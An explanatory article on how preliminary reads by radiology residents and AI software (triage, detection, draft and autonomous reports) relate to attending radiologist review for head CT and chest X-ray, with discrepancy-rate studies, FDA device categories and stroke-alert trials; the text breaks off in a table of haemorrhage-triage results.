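# AI preliminary reads and radiologist oversight in chest and brain imaging

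## What is a preliminary read, and where does AI enter the reading of a scan?

A preliminary read is a first interpretation of a medical scan that clinicians may act on before a senior radiologist has confirmed it. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, usually for other doctors who order the scan and treat the patient. In teaching hospitals, the preliminary read often comes from a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. A fully qualified radiologist, called an attending (or a consultant in the UK), then reviews the same images and signs the final report, taking responsibility for the interpretation that enters the patient's record.

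Software makers have now built AI into several points of this process. Some products move urgent scans up the queue, others mark suspicious areas on the image, and newer ones write report text. These products cover two very common hospital examinations, the head CT and the chest X-ray. A head CT is a set of cross-sectional X-ray images that can show bleeding in or around the brain. A chest X-ray is a flat image of the lungs, heart and ribs.

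### From the scanner to the signed report

Suppose an emergency department sends a man for a head CT at two in the morning, after a fall. A technologist runs the scanner and sends the images to the hospital's picture archive, where radiologists and treating doctors can open them. The scan joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for interpretation. The resident on call opens it, finds a layer of blood pressing on the brain and phones the emergency physician. That call, or the short written report that goes with it, is the preliminary read. The emergency physician can then call a neurosurgeon or reverse the patient's blood thinners. At seven the attending does the overread, a second review of the same images with the resident's report alongside, then confirms or changes the report and signs it.

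The American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, covers this sequence in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025. The College accepts that a preliminary report may direct immediate treatment and will very likely be incomplete. It asks departments to label the report as preliminary and to archive it, because clinicians may have based decisions on it. If the final interpretation differs significantly, the treating doctor should be told as soon as possible, in a way that reasonably ensures the message is received, and the final report should document the exchange. A difference that could change the patient's care counts as a major discrepancy, although studies of residents define the threshold differently. The parameter is guidance, and the College cautions against treating it as a legal standard of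 care.

A clinic might send a woman with a cough for a chest X-ray on a weekday afternoon. The technologist takes the image and a resident writes a report. The report stays inside the radiology department until the attending has gone over the image with the resident, corrected the text and signed it, and then it goes to the clinic.

A resident read both patients' scans first and an attending read them second, but the cases differed in whether treatment could start between the two reads. If the resident overlooks a pneumonia on the clinic patient's X-ray, the attending can correct the report before the clinic receives it. If the resident overlooks the bleed at two in the morning, the man may have gone home and the blood may have spread by the time the attending finds it. An overread at seven can still bring him back, and it can stop a treatment he never needed, but it cannot recover the five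 hours lost. Hospitals accept this risk because a patient with a real bleed would lose those same hours if nobody could act until an attending had signed the report.

The type of scan does not fully determine when the review happens. If the woman with the cough had gone to an emergency department, the physician there might well have looked at the X-ray and started antibiotics before any radiologist opened it. NORCAL Group, a malpractice insurer, mentions images that emergency staff interpret as a particular source of differences between first and final readings. A head CT at midday, by contrast, may go straight to an attending. How much protection a review gives depends on what clinicians could already have done by the time it took place.

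### Four roles for AI

When AI analyses a scan before a radiologist does, it takes the resident's role by supplying all or part of a first interpretation. The radiologist then acts as the attending, checking the AI's output and taking responsibility for the final report.

AI systems vary widely in how much of the interpretation they supply. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, places these systems on a spectrum from low to high autonomy. For head CTs and chest X-rays, the range covers four roles: triage, detection, draft report and autonomous report. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device and classifies it by intended use. The definitions below come from the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

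Triage software has the narrowest task. It checks each new scan for a specific urgent finding, such as bleeding on a head CT or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. If it finds signs of one, it moves the scan up the worklist or sends an alert. The FDA category (section 892.2080) limits it to notifying a designated list of clinicians that time-sensitive images are ready for review. The software may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these devices also bars them from providing any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The FDA (2020) placed CuraRad-ICH, a program that looks for bleeding on head CT, in this category. The radiologist still interprets every scan in full, whether or not the software flags it.

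Who sees the flag first depends on the product. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for chest X-rays, puts a passive flag in the picture archive and sends no active alert, according to the clearance document republished by Innolitics. It also shows the technologist which cases it has prioritised, but no diagnostic information. The regulation refers to clinicians in general, so those notified may include a neurosurgeon or a stroke team. A surgeon who opens a flagged scan after an alert could make a decision before any radiologist has looked at it.

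Triage directly changes the order in which scans are read. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation in which the average time to a report on a chest X-ray with a collapsed lung fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. Without safeguards, though, the longest waits could grow, because moving one scan up the queue pushes others down. A real deployment on CT scans with blood clots in the lung arteries produced a smaller reduction, from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

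Detection software outlines or highlights suspected abnormalities on the image, and the radiologist usually sees these marks while interpreting the scan. The radiologist decides whether each mark is right and must also search the rest of the image for anything the software missed. The basic FDA category, the "medical image analyzer" (section 892.2070), covers devices that direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image. By definition, these devices do not replace a qualified radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis. A wider category (892.2090) covers software that also characterises what it finds, and another (892.2060) covers software that assesses whether a lesion looks suspicious for cancer.

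DeepTek CXR Analyzer is a typical case. The FDA text on Innolitics's site describes it as an aid for radiologists to use during reading, with highlights in four groups: lungs, pleura (the lining around the lungs), heart and hardware. Companies are still introducing similar products. Imaging Technology News's *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported the September clearance of a chest X-ray detector built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

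The FDA requires makers of triage software to show that it triages effectively, for example by getting clinicians to the prioritised scans sooner. Makers of detection software must show that readers perform better with it than without it. Both groups also test the software alone, but the FDA assumes in its regulations that a clinician will review the images, so good results on these tests don't establish how patients would fare without that review.

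With an AI draft report, the software writes the findings and often the conclusion. The radiologist sees the draft first, compares it with the images, edits it and signs. If the hospital withholds the draft until the radiologist signs, review comes before anyone acts, as with the clinic patient's chest X-ray. If clinicians can open the draft earlier, it works as a preliminary read, whatever the hospital calls it. In either case, the radiologist has to examine the whole scan, because the draft won't mention an abnormality that the software missed.

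In July 2026, the eCFR's *Radiology Devices* list had no category named for report drafting. Products are nonetheless coming. Aidoc (2026) has an FDA "Breakthrough" designation for chest X-ray drafting, which speeds up review but is not clearance, and a2z Radiology AI (2026) has European certification for a program that covers head and chest CT.

The American College of Radiology holds that technologists, nurses and other nonphysician staff should not interpret scans, even under supervision, though it exempts doctors in training. Under its definition, a draft can count as an interpretation even if only a radiologist will see it, because the definition depends on the content of the text and not on who has access to it. The rule addresses members of the healthcare team, but the same reasoning makes it hard to treat a full AI draft as mere clerical help.

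An autonomous report goes to the treating clinician, or into the record, and no radiologist reviews it before it is used. Radiologists may still choose which kinds of scan the software handles, and they may check a sample of its reports afterwards, though clinicians may have acted on them by then. The FDA list has no category with this name either, and the detection categories expressly exclude replacing a clinician's review.

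These roles are listed from least to most independent, but the risk to the patient does not rise in quite the same order. An incorrect full draft that only the radiologist sees may do less harm than an incorrect alert that mobilizes a surgical team.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate such software is. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a finding that the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of scans without the finding that it correctly clears. A department also needs to know the prevalence, which is the share of all its scans that contain the finding.

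In a hypothetical set of 1,000 head CTs, 50 show bleeding. Triage software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag 45 of the 50 bleeds and miss 5. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 950 scans without bleeding, which is 47 or 48. The radiologist would therefore receive 92 or 93 alerts, and about half of them would be wrong, even though sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%. False alerts are this common because scans without bleeding outnumber scans with it by 19 to 1.

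Statisticians call the share of alerts that are right the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above this gives 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%. The same software would behave quite differently in other departments:

| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Bleeds with no alert |
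|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 49 or 50 | 15% | 1 |
| 50 | 45 | 47 or 48 | 49% | 5 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20 |

An outpatient clinic might resemble the first row and a trauma centre the last. Test results need careful interpretation for the same reason. The FDA's rules for detection and diagnosis software let makers add cases from important groups of patients so that the test contains enough of them. If those additions raise the share of scans with bleeding, the alerts will look more reliable in the test than they are in routine use.

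The effect of the 5 missed bleeds depends on the software's role. With triage software, those scans stay in the ordinary queue, so a radiologist reads them later than the flagged scans, and perhaps later than without the software. Detection software would leave the scans unmarked, and a draft report would not mention bleeding, so in both cases the radiologist has to find the blood unaided. If the software issued autonomous reports with the same accuracy, 5 patients with bleeding on the brain would receive a report that showed none. That is about 1 in 180 of the 907 or 908 scans that the software cleared.

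### How many devices there are

Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 entries from September 1995 to December 2025 on the FDA's public list of AI devices. The agency's radiology panel handled 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. Authorizations across all specialties rose from an average of 1.8 a year up to 2014 to 331 in 2025. About 96% went through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, a less formal count that runs into 2026, puts the radiology total at 1,230.

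The number of distinct products is smaller, because each entry records one authorization and the same device can appear again after an update. Golshani and Joseph did not divide the radiology total by role or body part, so it includes scans of every organ. GigHz (2026), the software company that Golshani founded, noted when it announced the study that the records show what the FDA has authorized but do not measure clinical adoption or benefit to patients.

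## How are radiology trainees supervised, and how often are they wrong?

In the United States, a future radiologist spends a year in general clinical work after medical school and then four years in a radiology residency. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026) accredits residency programs and sets their rules. Residents gain independence in stages, but an attending must review every scan they interpret.

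### Levels of supervision

The ACGME distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the attending is physically with the resident for the key parts of the work or follows it live by video or a similar link. Under indirect supervision, the attending is immediately available to advise and can step in to supervise directly, but isn't watching. Under oversight, the loosest level, the attending reviews the work and gives feedback after the patient has received care.

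The same definitions apply in every specialty, so radiology departments have to work out how they apply to reading images. An attending who goes through a chest X-ray with a resident before the report leaves the department is supervising directly. A resident on call at night usually has indirect supervision, with an attending available by phone, and the overread the next morning is a form of oversight.

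Residents need at least 12 months of radiology rotations before they may interpret scans without direct supervision. The program must also assess and document each resident's competence before that resident works independently. Programs largely decide how to test competence for night work. Cottage Health's *Radiology Resident Physician Supervision Policy* describes one approach, in which faculty evaluate residents for 12 months and then put them through an eight-hour simulated night on call.

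Radiology residents used to need six months of training before taking independent call. When ACGME's radiology committee proposed raising this to 12 months, supporters argued that nobody could learn to work safely without supervision in half a year, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Residency programs face sweeping changes*. Delaney and Gunderman (2007) surveyed 303 members of the program directors' association for *Should 12 Months of Training Be Required Before Diagnostic Radiology Residents Take Independent Call?* Of the 147 who replied, 66.1% opposed the change and 21.1% supported it. By then, the committee had already accepted the change, with a start date of July 2008.

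A resident on call must have a supervisor, who can be a senior resident, a fellow (a doctor in further training after residency) or a faculty attending. If the supervisor is another trainee, a faculty member must still be available. ACGME's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) rules out supervision by an outside night-reading company unless the company's radiologist is also a faculty member and is on duty.

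ACGME requires faculty to review all the studies that residents interpret, and says they should sign the reports within 24 hours. The review is a core requirement, but the 24-hour limit is classed as a detail, so well-performing programs have some room to depart from it. ACGME also holds the attending ultimately responsible for the patient's care, although every physician involved shares that responsibility.

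British hospitals can work in much the same way. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, described the system at Nottingham University Hospitals, which has more than 1,300 beds and a major trauma centre. Residents in their second to fifth year of specialty training report CT and MRI scans overnight, clinicians treat patients based on those reports, and a consultant reviews them the next morning. During the three weeks of the study, in June and July 2022, however, consultants did not review 21 scans reported by senior residents, about 2% of the overnight total. ACGME's rule would not allow this in a US program.

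### A night on call

In the earlier example of the man whose head CT joins the worklist at two in the morning, the resident has to decide whether to report the scan alone or phone the attending first. ACGME requires programs to set guidelines on when residents must phone the attending, and expects residents to know the limits of their authority.

The preliminary read then goes to the emergency department, usually quite fast, and treatment can begin. In *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment*, Weinberg, Richter and colleagues (2015) studied a call system in which emergency reports took 31.7 minutes on average.

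If the attending disagrees at the morning overread, the correction often comes with a grade. One common scheme is RADPEER, which radiologists also use to review each other's work. Its grades reflect whether the reader should have got the finding right and whether the error matters clinically. A grade of 3b, for instance, means the reader missed a clinically significant finding that they should have identified.

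The correction must then reach someone who can act on it. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes how Asan Medical Center in Seoul does this. For a critical finding, the attending phones a designated liaison doctor on a dedicated line and enters the case in a reporting system, which automatically texts the doctors on call. For a minor finding, the attending only enters it in the system. Staff then phone the patient and explain whether to return to the emergency department or go to a clinic.

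Following up with patients after they leave can be difficult. Some patients at Asan declined to return to the emergency department and went to a clinic instead, and the hospital lost track of 73 of the 759 patients it recalled over eight years. Follow-up is easier if the patient hasn't left. Walter reports in *Study finds low overall discrepancy rate between residents, attending radiologists* that Mellnick and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, found that more than 76% of patients with a discrepancy were still in the hospital when the attending discovered it.

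US hospitals also have a financial reason to have an attending look at each scan. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays a physician's fee for an interpretation if a physician other than a resident has "performed or reviewed" it (section 415.180, eCFR, *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, 2026). For most other services involving a resident, the supervising physician must be present during the key portion, but in radiology Medicare will still pay the fee if the attending reviews the scan hours after the resident has interpreted it.

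At training sites outside metropolitan areas, Medicare also pays if the resident interprets the scan while the supervising physician is present over a live audio and video link. The patient's record must then document how much that physician took part. Section 415.180 does not specify how closely or how soon an attending must look at the images to have "reviewed" them. It sets a condition for payment and does not stop clinicians from acting on the preliminary read before the attending reviews the images.

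### How often residents and attendings disagree

Researchers usually estimate residents' error rates by counting how often attendings change the residents' reports. In one of the largest of these studies, by Weinberg and colleagues, 93 residents reported 416,413 imaging studies between October 2009 and December 2013. Attendings scored 135,902 of the reports, about a third, on a modified RADPEER scale and recorded a major discrepancy in 1.7% of those.

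The rate was 3.7% for MRI, 2.4% for CT, 1.4% for X-rays and 0.6% for ultrasound. The X-ray figure covers all parts of the body, so it is only a rough guide to chest X-rays. The rate also fell slightly with experience, from 1.8% in residents' first year of taking call to 1.5% in their third.

Few of the errors in such studies seriously harm patients. Montgomery, Ahn and colleagues (2013) summarise work by Ruchman and colleagues, who examined 11,908 emergency studies at a community hospital and found major discrepancies in 2.6%. About 93% of the discrepancies had no significant negative effect on the patient, 6.9% had some negative effect and 0.3% had a significant one. If those percentages refer to the roughly 310 major discrepancies, about 21 patients were negatively affected to some degree and one significantly.

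The Seoul figures are lower still, but they count only patients who were recalled. Son and colleagues found that the hospital had recalled 0.4% of emergency patients (759 of 171,419) because an attending disagreed with a resident's reading of a CT or MRI. Of the 686 recalled patients with follow-up, 147 needed hospital admission and 41 had an adverse outcome, nearly always a delayed operation. One patient went to intensive care, and none died in the hospital within 30 days. About 1 in 4,200 of all the emergency patients therefore had an adverse outcome, not counting any among recalled patients lost to follow-up.

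Dean and colleagues reported much more disagreement in Nottingham. Consultants differed from residents on 144 of 993 overnight scans, or 14.5%. Most differences were minor, but 5.6% of scans had a discrepancy that could have altered treatment, including 1.8% with a major one. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, a study of 1,250 CT scans at a specialist hospital, reports a similar overall discrepancy rate of 14%, and a major discrepancy rate of 6%.

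The Nottingham team reviewed the records two years later and found no documented harm, even in the cases with major discrepancies. They thought the consultants' prompt corrections might explain this, but their study could not establish it. In all the reassuring studies above, an attending checked the residents' work within hours, so the results do not show what would have happened to the patients if nobody had checked.

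In brain imaging, discrepancy rates differ by more than a factor of ten. In the largest series, Sistrom and Deitte tracked nearly 22,000 preliminary reads of the head, neck and spine at the University of Florida over about five years. Chan discussed their results in an editorial, *What Factors Affect the Discrepancy Rate Between Preliminary Resident Interpretations of Neuroimaging* (2008). Miyakoshi and colleagues studied neurologic CT scans at a trauma centre, and Montgomery and colleagues counted discrepancies on adult head CTs at their own institution in 2011.

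| Series | Scans | Any discrepancy | More serious discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistrom and Deitte | Nearly 22,000 CT and MRI scans of head, neck and spine | 3.91% | 0.86% "significant" |
| Miyakoshi and colleagues | 6,852 neurologic CTs | 3.3% | 2.5% "significant", 0.8% changed treatment |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 2,767 adult head CTs | 0.8% | 0.1% changed treatment |
| Dean and colleagues | 506 neuroradiology scans, mostly head CTs | 11.7% | 4.5% could have changed treatment, including 1.6% "major" |

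Much of the variation in this table comes from how each team counted, so the table does not show that residents in Nottingham are ten times worse than residents elsewhere.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Studies don't agree on what makes a discrepancy major, and a review of 6,109 emergency CTs by Montgomery and colleagues shows how much this matters. They sorted the discrepancies into four grades. Grade 1 had no significant immediate effect. Grade 2 could have had one, but the patient received the right treatment anyway because of other findings or symptoms. Grade 3 changed the patient's treatment, and grade 4 could have led to a serious adverse outcome if nobody had corrected it.

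Residents had 139 discrepancies of all grades (2.3% of scans). Of these, 38 (0.6% of scans) were grade 3 or 4, which the authors counted as "major" in their comparisons. They noted that other researchers might have included some grade 2 cases. Counting all grade 2 cases as major would raise the total to 68 (1.1% of scans).

The mix of scans has a similar effect. Suppose two departments have equally skilled residents, who match Weinberg and colleagues' rates of 1.4% on X-rays and 2.4% on CT. A department whose work is 80% X-rays and 20% CT will have an overall rate of 1.6%, while one with the opposite mix will have a rate of 2.2%.

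Case mix can even make more experienced residents look less accurate. Mellnick and colleagues examined more than 153,000 studies from 2013 and 2014 and found an overall discrepancy rate of 1.4%. The rate rose from 1.31% in residents' first year of call to 1.88% in their third, the opposite of the trend that Weinberg and colleagues saw. Mellnick's group thought work assignments were the likely cause. Walter reports that senior residents read most of the inpatient scans, which had a higher discrepancy rate.

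Some studies also leave out whole groups of errors. Son and colleagues counted only patients whom the hospital recalled after discharge, so their 0.4% excludes reports that an attending corrected while the patient was still in the hospital. In St. Louis, patients who were still in the hospital accounted for about three-quarters of the discrepancies. The Seoul rate is therefore a poor measure of how often residents are wrong, though it may be a good measure of how often patients have to come back.

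A discrepancy rate also doesn't measure the share of abnormal scans a resident gets right. Nearly all these studies divide the number of errors by the total number of scans, and many emergency scans are normal. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs with 50 bleeds, a resident who misses 5 bleeds and makes no other mistake has a discrepancy rate of 0.5% but a sensitivity of 90%. Comparing residents with an AI product's published sensitivity requires converting the discrepancy rate to a sensitivity, and most discrepancy studies don't report the number of abnormal scans needed to do that.

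*On-Call Radiology Resident Preliminary Report Major Discrepancies* (Szymanski, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies. Pooling makes an average more precise but doesn't correct for differences in how the original graders defined a major discrepancy. Benchmarks have the same problem. Ruutiainen and colleagues proposed a benchmark of 4.0% for major discrepancies on CT, based on 45,608 imaging studies from one academic institution. In Britain, Dean and colleagues found no Royal College, national or regional standard for an acceptable rate, and advised against applying one figure to hospitals that organise their work differently.

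### What makes an error more likely

The best evidence on long shifts comes from one academic centre, where residents worked 12-hour nights. *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* covers 8,062 reports from the first half of 2010. Attendings identified the major discrepancies, and the residency program director checked each one to keep the definition consistent. There were 79 major discrepancies, a rate of 1.0%.

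The rate of major discrepancies was about 1% over the first ten hours of the shift and 2% over the last two. After the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, the number of scans in the shift and several other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours. This estimate is based on about 23 errors, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.18 to 3.21, so the true increase could be small or much more than a doubling. The number of scans per shift made no clear difference, so workload alone did not explain the increase. But the final hours of a night shift fall in the early morning, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a long shift from that of working against the body clock.

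Dean and colleagues found no consistent rise in discrepancies towards the end of the night in Nottingham, but this is only weak evidence against the American result. They tested all discrepancies together, and most were minor. The 18 major ones were spread over 13 hourly blocks, so the study could easily have missed a doubling in the rate of major errors.

In the American study, the type of scan mattered more than the time of day. The odds of a major discrepancy were more than five times as high for CT and ultrasound as for X-rays, and 1.81 times as high for inpatients as for emergency patients. A CT contains far more images than a chest X-ray, and an inpatient may already have had surgery or have several illnesses, so the trainee has more to find and explain.

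Most errors by residents are missed findings. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* calls these perceptual errors and distinguishes them from interpretive errors, in which the reader gets the diagnosis wrong. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed treatment were missed findings. In Seoul, perceptual errors accounted for 519 of the 686 recalls, but patients with interpretive errors were more likely to need admission (33% against 18%).

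Because a high share of errors are misses, an attending has to do more than check each statement in the report against the scan. That check would catch most interpretive errors, since the wrong diagnosis is written in the report, but very few perceptual ones, since a resident's report, like an AI draft, won't mention a missed finding.

### How reliable is the attending?

All of these studies treat the attending's final report as correct, so any change the attending makes counts as a resident error. But attendings also disagree with one another. Montgomery and colleagues cite Babiarz and Yousem, who found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when subspecialty-trained neuroradiologists reviewed imaging that their colleagues had interpreted. Montgomery and colleagues also cite a year of peer review at a children's hospital, which found an overall discrepancy rate of 3.6% among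 practising radiologists across 5,278 studies.

These rates are close to the residents' rates, and Weinberg and colleagues concluded that their residents' discrepancies fell within the range of variation among faculty. The peer-review studies used different scans and different graders, so the comparison has all the problems described above and doesn't establish that residents read as well as attendings. The results do show that some of the "errors" in the resident studies were cases where two competent readers could reasonably differ or where the resident was right.

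Attendings differ in how they grade residents' reads as well as in how they interpret the images. Sistrom and Deitte tested six factors that might explain disagreement in the Florida series, including the resident, the attending, the type of scan and the part of the body, and found that the attending explained the most. Chan argues in an editorial that the nine attendings probably saw much the same things but had different thresholds for recording a disagreement. One might mark a resident down for not mentioning a harmless variation in the sinuses, while another would not. Mild brain shrinkage in a 40-year-old could count as trivial, or as significant because it may be an early sign of HIV infection.

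Individual residents' agreement rates ranged from about 89% to 99%, but few of the differences between residents were statistically significant after adjusting for the other factors. Sistrom and Deitte therefore advised caution in using simple disagreement rates to compare residents or decide who needs extra training. Their full model explained only about 11% of the variation (adjusted R-squared 0.11). The rest may come from the difficulty of individual scans or from chance.

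None of these counts include errors that the resident and the attending both make. If both miss a bleed, their reports agree and the study counts the scan as read correctly. This may happen more often than it would if the two read the scan independently, because the attending normally sees the resident's report during the overread and may search less thoroughly after reading that the scan is normal. Finding such errors would require a later scan, an operation or another reader who has not seen either report.

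### Residents overnight or attendings around the clock

Some hospitals have stopped relying on the morning overread and now keep an attending in the building all night. Son and colleagues describe a worldwide move in this direction in emergency radiology, though cost and the reluctance of trainees and attendings have slowed it. Walter attributes the change at some hospitals to concerns about quality.

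The main medical argument for having an attending on site is that the final report can come sooner. Residents already supply a first report quickly, so the benefit is that clinicians rely on an unconfirmed report for less time. The Seoul data give this some support. Among recalled patients, 24.4% of those whose final report came more than nine hours after the preliminary one needed admission, compared with 17.2% of those with an earlier final report. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of admission were 1.65 times as high in the group with later reports. Adverse outcomes were also twice as common when no attending had been on site (7.4% against 3.7%).

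The study included only patients with a discrepancy, so it can't show whether an attending on site would have prevented any discrepancies. In the adjusted analysis of adverse outcomes, digestive disease was the only significant predictor, which suggests that the patients' illnesses explain at least part of the difference between shifts. And 39% of the recalls came from periods when an attending was in the building. Even then, a patient can go home on a resident's report before the attending has reviewed it.

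The argument for having residents work alone at night is mostly educational. A resident who reads a scan alone has to commit to an answer, knowing that a patient's treatment may depend on it, and learns the next day whether the attending agreed. With an attending present, the resident can wait for the attending's answer. ACGME expects residents to take part in on-call work throughout their last three years and requires that work to consist of interpreting and managing active cases. Programs may not fill residents' shifts mainly with re-reviewing scans that someone else has already reported. A hospital that brings in overnight attendings therefore has to keep giving residents first reads of their own.

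The two arrangements can coexist. At the University of Maryland Medical Center, residents stay in the hospital overnight with 24-hour oversight from attendings on site, according to its *Curriculum*. How independent they are depends on who opens the scan first and whether the resident's report goes to the emergency department before the attending has seen it. If the report goes out first, patients face much the same risk as before, but for a shorter time. Waiting for the attending makes patients safer from the resident's errors, but they may wait longer for a first answer, and the resident gets less practice at giving one.

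Overnight attendings probably improve safety only slightly in absolute terms, because few patients suffered recorded harm under the older system. The educational loss is harder to judge, because the discrepancy studies follow residents only during training. Weinberg and colleagues reported that a typical graduate had received scores on about 2,700 preliminary reports, but none of these studies measured whether radiologists who trained with fewer unsupervised nights make more mistakes as attendings.

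## What does AI do with brain scans before a radiologist reads them?

On brain scans, triage software is mainly used to flag bleeding inside the skull and blockages in the large arteries that supply the brain. Both can kill or disable a patient within hours. An alert about bleeding usually goes to the radiologist, who would have read the scan anyway, but an alert about a blocked artery can go straight to the stroke team, who may start arranging treatment before any radiologist has reported.

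### Flagging bleeding on a head CT

The software analyses a head CT taken without contrast dye and can alert the radiologist within one or two minutes of the end of the scan, according to *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of one such product. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* describes a typical set-up using software from the company Aidoc. A small window on the radiologist's workstation lists the flagged scans, shows selected images from each and can sound an alert.

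The radiologist can then open the flagged scan immediately, finish the current one first or ignore the alert. If the scan shows blood, the radiologist phones the emergency physician, as the resident did for the man who fell. Nobody outside the radiology department acts before that call, so the alert affects when the scan is read but not who reads it first. Radiologists read unflagged scans in worklist order.

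The way AI alerts radiologists to a scan seems to affect how long the scan waits to be read. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested different kinds of alert in a busy academic department between 2017 and 2019. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting times, Health Imaging reported, but moving flagged scans up the worklist cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per scan. A likely reason is that a radiologist can ignore a pop-up but normally opens whichever scan is next on the list.

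### Flagging a blocked artery on CT angiography

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist may be able to pull the clot out through a thin tube, usually threaded up from the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts, but many hospitals can't perform it. A doctor at a smaller hospital therefore has to recognise the blockage, phone a larger centre and arrange an ambulance.

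The software analyses a CT angiogram, a scan taken after an injection of contrast dye that makes the arteries visible. Viz LVO, originally called ContaCT, is one widely studied product. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* describes it as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". It is "parallel" because it sends the alert while the hospital's normal reading of the scan continues. The FDA authorised the product in 2018, after the company showed that it could notify a specialist of a suspected blockage sooner. The authorisation created the triage category that later products have used.

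The alert goes to a neurovascular specialist, such as a stroke neurologist, who can preview the images on a phone. According to the FDA's order, these previews are compressed and not for diagnosis. Before making any decision about care, the specialist is supposed to open the full-quality images on a diagnostic viewer and talk to the treating physician. In a later summary for the same product, the FDA says clinicians should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis".

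If the software finds nothing, the specialist gets no message and the angiogram waits for the radiologist as usual. In a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA warned that some users might not know what these products were for and stressed that the software cannot rule out a blockage. Some products were not designed or tested for every artery in the brain, so they may send no alert for a clot in an artery they do not check.

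### When an alert works as a preliminary read

An alert to a stroke team meets the definition of a preliminary read, even if the product is labeled as triage, because it comes before the radiologist's report and notifies a doctor who can start treatment of a suspected finding. Imaging Technology News (2018) described this as the purpose of ContaCT, because patients usually wait for a radiologist to review the images and then notify the specialist.

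The alert can arrive before a radiologist can view the scan. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied Viz software at four stroke centres around Houston. Sending and analysing the images took less than five minutes on average, and the alert often reached the team's phones before the angiogram was available in the hospital's picture archive. The team could also use the app to view the images and message one another about the patient.

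Two hospitals in Catalonia gave the software a more direct role in decisions. They have no stroke neurologist on site at the time of the scan, so a neurologist at a larger centre in Barcelona assesses patients by video and decides whether to transfer them. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) describes what changed when these neurologists began to receive results from Methinks Stroke Suite, a triage product that looks for signs of a blocked artery on both the plain head CT and the angiogram. If the software gave a high probability of a blockage on the plain CT, and the neurologist thought the patient might benefit from thrombectomy, the protocol encouraged a transfer without waiting for an angiogram, the scan that normally shows the clot.

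The FDA expects a specialist to look at the images before acting on a Viz LVO alert, so the alert could fairly be described as only a prompt and the specialist's opinion as the real preliminary read. But an emergency physician who gets a call from a resident can also open the scan, and hospitals still have an attending check the resident's read because treatment may depend on it. The same reasoning applies to an alert that leads a team to prepare for thrombectomy.

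A resident who finds no blockage can say so and takes some responsibility for having looked, whereas triage software sends an alert only when it detects a possible blockage. The absence of an alert is not meant to indicate that the arteries are clear, but a stroke team that has come to expect alerts may still find it reassuring.

### Two early prospective studies

Between January 2021 and February 2022, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues switched on the alerts at one Houston hospital after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, helps separate the software's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before their hospital's alerts were fully in use and 103 after.

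The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 to 88 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The proportion of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not clearly differ, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute reduction would suggest, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

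The trial tested the alerts together with the phone viewer and group messaging, so it can't show how much of the time saved was due to the AI. Staff also knew colleagues could see how quickly they responded, which may have made them faster. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it provides little evidence about people whose blocked artery the software missed or about teams who responded to a false alert.

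The results for bleeding were less encouraging. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) compared 3,716 head CTs that radiologists read without AI in May and June 2021 with 6,238 that they read with it that autumn. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* identifies the hospital as the University of Alabama at Birmingham and the product as Aidoc's. The software notified radiologists through a pop-up display.

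| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
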